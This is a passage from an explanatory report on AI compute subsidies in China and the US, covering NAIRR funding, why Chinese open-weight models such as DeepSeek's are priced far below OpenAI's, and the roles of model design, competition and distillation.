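American start-ups get little from NAIRR, but they need subsidies less than Chinese start-ups do. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the US in 2025, 23 times as much as in China, according to Stanford's figures in Heffernan. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's own investment, but the gap in private investment is still more than 50 times the highest estimate of China's yearly compute subsidies, about $5 billion. When a Chinese city pays half a start-up's rent, it provides, on a small scale, the kind of support that start-ups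 in California get from venture funds.

Among Western researchers, American academics have the most reason to envy China's subsidised compute. NAIRR's planners asked for $2.6 billion over six years, and the pilot has run on much less. In one comparison, Chinese conference papers report more hardware than those from any other country, though this may be because some have company authors. Chinese academics are therefore probably at least as well served as their Western colleagues, despite China's shortage of good chips. The evidence does not support a stronger claim, because no government publishes how many card-hours its academics receive.

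### Why Chinese open models are cheap

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run them. These open-weight models are very cheap to use. In July 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OKDIARIO's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial para robots*. The Spanish newspaper attributes the low prices to a state strategy to make computing abundant and cheap.

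Subsidies can explain only a small part of the price difference. On the generous assumption that public money paid half of DeepSeek's costs and DeepSeek passed on the whole saving, its prices would double without the subsidy, to $0.87 for input and $1.74 for output. OpenAI's prices would still be about six times as high for input and 17 times as high for output.

A free training run would hardly matter either. Two months on 10,000 of the Zhengzhou node's cards would cost about 70 million yuan. A model that handled 1% of the 140 trillion tokens that Chinese models processed each day in March 2026 would spread this cost over 511 trillion tokens a year, or 0.14 yuan (2 US cents) per million tokens. Experiments and failed runs could multiply the training cost several times, but even ten times the cost would be 20 cents per million tokens.

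Model design explains more of the price difference. Many Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. They also store their parameters in fewer bits. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at 8 bits each and needs seven of Huawei's 144-GB cards. At 4 bits it takes up 500 GB and fits on four. American developers use these methods too, so design alone cannot explain prices that differ by a factor of ten or more.

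Competition probably explains the rest of the price gap, because it limits what Chinese developers can charge. Once a developer publishes its model's parameters, any cloud company can offer the same model, and the price falls towards the cost of running it. OpenAI, by contrast, controls which companies may offer its models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, even counting the Chinese firms' income from advertising and cloud services.

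Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, makes a cheap model worth using, but it doesn't lower the cost of computing each token. The Institute for Progress thinks it closes about half of the lead that America's compute should provide. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, also says the practice explains much of why Chinese models are so close, along with talent and loopholes in the export controls. Chan is more moderate, arguing that distillation can improve a model only so far and that the Chinese laboratories' published research contains real innovations.

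Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Companies that download a model run it on their own computers or on ones rented from a cloud provider, so Chinese cities don't pay for the electricity or the chips.

Inside China the subsidies have more influence on use, because token vouchers go directly to the firms that buy the service. These vouchers fit the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account best. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian warns that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. A clinic that uses a voucher to try a chatbot counts as an AI adopter in the statistics, even if it doesn't pay for the service after the voucher runs out.
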